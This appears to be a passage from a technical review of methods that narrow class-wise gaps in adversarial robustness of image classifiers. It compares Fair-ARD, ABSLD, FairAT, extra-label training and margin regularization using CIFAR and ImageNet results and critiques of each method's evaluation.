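The first term trains the student to predict the true label of the clean image $x$. The second pulls the student's prediction on the attacked image $x'$ towards the teacher's prediction on $x$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly both networks spread their probabilities.

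In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness*, Yue, Mou and colleagues measured how much of a WideResNet-34-10 teacher's robustness a ResNet-18 student keeps on CIFAR-10. They tested ARD and three variants. IAD relies less on the teacher's predictions where they seem unreliable, RSLAD uses the teacher's soft labels for clean images too, and MTARD adds a second teacher that specialises in clean images. The table gives the student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack as a share of the teacher's.

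| Method | Cat | Automobile |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 72.5% | 93.1% |
| IAD | 79.8% | 94.7% |
| RSLAD | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| MTARD | 63.5% | 96.1% |

All four students had a higher normalised standard deviation than the teacher. When Yue and colleagues made the students larger, this measure fell to about the teacher's level or lower. They conclude that a small network has too little capacity to learn the hard classes well if training treats all classes equally.

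Distillation changes the gap much less when it is measured in percentage points. The students' accuracies imply that the teacher got 23.3% of cats right, so the ARD student lost 6.4 points on cats and the RSLAD student lost 2.4. A similar TRADES network scored 77.1% on its best class. If the teacher did equally well on automobiles, the ARD student lost about 5 points on them and the RSLAD student about 4. Most of the students' gap was therefore already in the teacher.

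### Fair-ARD

Fair-ARD multiplies the distillation loss by a class weight. To set the weights, Yue and colleagues count how many PGD steps it takes to fool the network on each training image. The weight for class $i$ is proportional to $1/\kappa_i^{\beta}$, where $\kappa_i$ is the class's average count and they set $\beta$ to 2. The weights are scaled to average 1. If attacks need four steps on average for cats and eight for automobiles, cats get four times the weight of automobiles.

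The step count distinguishes an image that fails after one step from one that fails after nine. Robust accuracy counts both as errors, although the first is much closer to the decision boundary. However, the step count gives the same value to an image that fails at the tenth and last step as to one that never fails.

The table gives average robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 students, with the worst class in brackets. All figures are averages of five runs.

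| Base method | Equal weights | Fair-ARD weights |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.05% (16.9%) | 49.13% (29.2%) |
| IAD | 48.95% (18.6%) | 49.28% (25.6%) |
| RSLAD | 51.18% (20.9%) | 51.23% (25.1%) |
| MTARD | 46.10% (16.1%) | 50.60% (22.6%) |

The worst class gained 4 to 12 points, and the average never fell. The gain was largest for ARD, the version on which Yue and colleagues tuned $\beta$.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* reported less favourable results in a retest. Three of the four weighted versions came within 0.6 points of their original worst-class figures, but Fair-ARD reached only 25.1%. The retest chose every checkpoint by the sum of average and worst-class accuracy, which raised plain RSLAD's worst-class accuracy to 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for the weighted version. At least for RSLAD, choosing a fairer checkpoint worked as well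 as weighting the classes.

### Why sharper labels help weak classes

Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD) changes the labels instead of the weights. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2023) begins with an experiment on label smoothing, which needs no teacher model. A smoothing coefficient of 0.2 lowers the correct class's probability in the label from 1 to 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other classes.

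One ResNet-18 was trained with a coefficient of 0.2 for every class, and a second with 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. Under PGD, robust accuracy on the two weakest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average barely changed (52.1% and 52.4%). A MobileNet-v2, another small network, showed a similar pattern.

The gradient of the cross-entropy explains much of this effect. The upward push on the right class's logit (the network's raw score before it becomes a probability) equals the label's probability for that class minus the network's. The label's probability is 0.95 for a hard class and 0.65 for an easy one. If the network gives the right class 0.60, the pushes are 0.35 and 0.05, a ratio of 7. If the network gives it only 0.10, the pushes are 0.85 and 0.55, a ratio of about 1.5. Unequal smoothing therefore works like a class weight that has little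 effect on badly misclassified images and a large effect on those near or just past the decision boundary.

Zhao and colleagues also present a theorem that unequal smoothing narrows the gap in error between a hard and an easy class. But they define error as cross-entropy, which depends on the network's confidence. Lowering its confidence on the easy class from 80% to 65% raises that class's cross-entropy from 0.22 to 0.43, which narrows the gap even if every prediction stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the network classifies more images from the hard class correctly under attack.

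### A temperature for each class

When it uses a teacher, ABSLD controls sharpness by dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. The table shows the same three logits at two temperatures.

| Class | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| Dog | 1 | 11.7% | 30.7% |
| Automobile | 0 | 1.6% | 18.6% |

The order of the classes stays the same, but the lower temperature gives a much sharper label. ABSLD therefore lowers the temperature for classes where the student does badly. With $R_k$ for the student's cross-entropy on attacked images of class $k$, and $\bar R$ for the average over classes, the update after each epoch is

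$$\tau_k\leftarrow\tau_k-\eta\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_j|R_j-\bar R|}.$$

Every temperature starts at 1, and the step size $\eta$ starts at 0.1. If the average loss is 1.0 and the cat class has the loss furthest from it, 1.6, the temperature for cats falls by 0.1. A class with a loss of 1.3 is half as far from the average, so its temperature falls by 0.05. ABSLD keeps a second set of temperatures for clean images and updates them the same way, using the clean losses.

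Because of the division, the temperature of the class furthest from the average always changes by a full step, however small the differences are. If the same class stays behind, its temperature keeps moving in the same direction until it reaches a limit, which is 0.5 or 5 on CIFAR-10. At the initial step size, the temperature for cats could reach the lower limit in five epochs.

Sharpening also relies on the teacher being right. If the teacher mistakes a cat for a dog, a lower temperature makes the wrong label more confident, and ABSLD's loss has no term for the true label to correct this. Zhao and colleagues include a correct teacher among the conditions of their theorem on temperatures. Teachers are most likely to be wrong about cats, the class that gets the sharpest labels.

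### ABSLD's results

The 2025 version compares ABSLD with other methods on a ResNet-18, using the same checkpoint rule for all. The figures are percentages under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.17 | 25.9 |
| WAT | 45.97 | 29.5 |
| DAFA | 48.05 | 29.0 |
| RSLAD | 51.25 | 25.5 |
| ABSLD | 50.25 | 31.0 |

RSLAD is the most suitable baseline for ABSLD, because ABSLD uses the same loss with different temperatures. ABSLD scored 5.5 points higher than RSLAD on the worst class and one point lower on average. On the worst class, it classified only 15 more images correctly than WAT and 20 more than DAFA. Its average was also higher than theirs, probably because it has a teacher and they don't. On a MobileNet-v2, ABSLD scored 30.3% on the worst class, compared with 23.9% for RSLAD, but its average was two points lower.

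An ablation tested the temperature idea without a teacher by adjusting the label smoothing for each class. This raised worst-class accuracy from 18.0% to 25.7% but lowered average accuracy from 47.2% to 46.1%. The benefit of unequal labels therefore holds under AutoAttack and doesn't depend on distillation, though this version did worse than WAT.

Another ablation fixed the temperatures at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones. Worst-class accuracy was 24.4% and average accuracy was 45.3%, both well below adaptive ABSLD. The normalised standard deviation was slightly better with fixed temperatures (0.251 compared with 0.256), so ranking the networks by this metric would have put the less accurate one first.

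ABSLD also achieved one of the few measurable gains on CIFAR-100. Compared with RSLAD, it raised accuracy on the worst 10% of classes from 3.7% to 5.6% on the ResNet-18, which is close to the limit of sampling error, and from 3.3% to 6.7% on the MobileNet-v2, which is beyond it. These classes still have almost no protection, and average accuracy fell by one to two points.

The 2025 version also suggests that class-specific temperatures reduce overfitting, because the gap between training and test loss was smaller in every class than with a method that reweights classes. Testing Zhang and colleagues' overfitting hypothesis requires this kind of class-by-class comparison, but this one uses cross-entropy. Soft labels discourage very confident predictions on training images, which can shrink the gap in cross-entropy without making the network more accurate on new images.

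### FairAT and hard examples

Fair adversarial training (FairAT) changes the images. Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, argue that a class's accuracy is too coarse a guide to where training should concentrate. A class weight treats all images of a class alike, even though some cats are easy to classify and some automobiles are hard. FairAT instead looks for individual images with high cross-entropy, meaning that the network is uncertain or wrong about them. Frontiers Journals' *Fair Adversarial Training by Identifying and Augmenting Hard Examples* (2025), a press release on the work, reports that the network's uncertainty closely follows the differences in robustness between classes.

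FairAT augments these hard examples throughout training, giving the network more varied versions of them. Weak classes have more hard examples, so they should get more of the extra variety without explicit class weights. Mou and colleagues report that a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 gained 2.13 points in average robust accuracy and 4.50 points on the worst class. It is unusual for a fairness method to improve both. The abstract doesn't give the baseline or the attack used for these figures. The press release lists reducing training compute as a goal for future work.

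FairAT seems to conflict with the finding in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that removing hard examples makes networks more robust. Both could be true if hard examples reduce robustness because networks memorise them, since an image that keeps changing is harder to memorise.

Using a finer signal to set weights can also make results worse. Yue and colleagues applied GAIRAT, an earlier method that weights each image by its own step count, to ARD. Worst-class accuracy was 32.6% under PGD but 18.9% under AutoAttack, and the average fell from 50.0% to 40.9%. Some images had weights several orders of magnitude larger than others, and Yue and colleagues suspect this distorted the gradients that PGD uses.

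### Extra labels on ImageNet

In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) add entries to the label instead of smoothing it. The extra entries record how the image was altered during training. The true class keeps a probability of 0.97, and the remaining 0.03 goes to the entry for the attack. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for ten epochs and tested it on clean images, corrupted images and images under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.03, or about 7.65/255. The table gives error rates, and the last column gives the standard deviation between classes under attack.

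| Training | Clean | Corrupted | PGD | Class spread, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 58.1% | 94.1% | 4.7 points |
| Adversarial | 32.2% | 71.4% | 70.3% | 15.8 points |
| Adversarial, extra labels | 26.7% | 66.4% | 32.7% | 15.3 points |

The abstract reports a 53.50% improvement in robustness, which is the relative fall in error from 70.3% to 32.7%. The spread between classes under attack hardly changed, so the improvement is mostly in the average.

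That average is also doubtful, because 67.3% accuracy under attack is only six points below the network's clean accuracy. A robust ImageNet model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* scored 48.4% under PGD at about half the budget. The extra outputs may have weakened the attack, which can raise the loss by shifting probability to or from them without changing the predicted class. Amerehi and Healy don't report AutoAttack, which could have revealed this.

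### Margins that depend on the class

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, MR², only on clean images. The researchers also removed the attacks from the spectral-penalty method when they used it as a baseline.

MR² divides the network's own logits by a class-specific number $\gamma_k$ during training, which Zhu and colleagues note acts like a class-dependent temperature. The effect is similar to ABSLD's, even though MR² gives hard classes a higher temperature and ABSLD gives them a lower one. With MR², the correct class needs a logit lead of 2.2 over a single rival to reach 90% probability when $\gamma_k$ is 1, and a lead of 4.4 when it is 2. ABSLD's sharper teacher labels also require a larger lead.

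The margins $\gamma_k$ come from a bound on the error on new data. One term of the bound grows with $\sum_k a_k/\gamma_k^2$, where $a_k$ is the average squared length of class $k$'s feature vectors. For a fixed average margin, this sum is smallest when $\gamma_k$ is proportional to $a_k^{1/3}$, so a class whose $a_k$ is eight times another's gets twice the margin. A second loss term pulls the features of each class closer together.

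On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-32, MR² raised clean accuracy on the hardest third of classes from 56.7% to 61.9% and on the easiest third from 84.5% to 85.9%. On ImageNet with a pre-trained network, it raised accuracy on the hardest third from 56.4% to 59.6%. Group DRO with classes as groups raised accuracy on the hardest third by less than one percentage point in both tests.

These gains may not carry over to adversarial training. MR² is based on the observation that hard classes have more scattered features, but Lee and colleagues found no apparent relation between feature variance and robust accuracy in an adversarially trained network.

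### Combining these changes with class weights

Labels and class weights enter the loss separately, so training can change both at once. Yue and colleagues added each of three existing fairness methods to ARD, which had a worst-class accuracy of 16.9% under AutoAttack. FRL raised it to 23.9%, Ma and colleagues' variance penalty to 25.9%, and CFA to 20.0%. All three did worse than Fair-ARD's weights in that comparison.

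The 2025 version of ABSLD combines class-specific temperatures with weights and radii. The weights follow the same rule as the temperatures but move in the opposite direction. The radii for weak classes can grow to 16/255.

| Method | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ABSLD | 50.25% | 31.0% |
| With class weights | 49.96% | 31.8% |
| With class weights and radii | 49.17% | 35.0% |

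Class weights increased the number of correctly classified images by only eight, probably because they respond to the same losses as the temperatures and have a similar effect. Larger radii added another 32. Sampling error could just about explain the full gain of four points, which came with a drop of about one point in the average.

Class weighting can also be used when generating training images. *FERD* (2025) covers distillation without the original training data, where a generator supplies the images, and generates more images for the less robust classes.

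None of these papers tests Fair-ARD or ABSLD with worst-case weights such as FAAL's. Adding them would be simple, since they could multiply the distillation loss as they do cross-entropy. Repeating the ABSLD experiment with FAAL's weights would show whether weights that change with every batch add more than the eight images gained from weights that change once per epoch.
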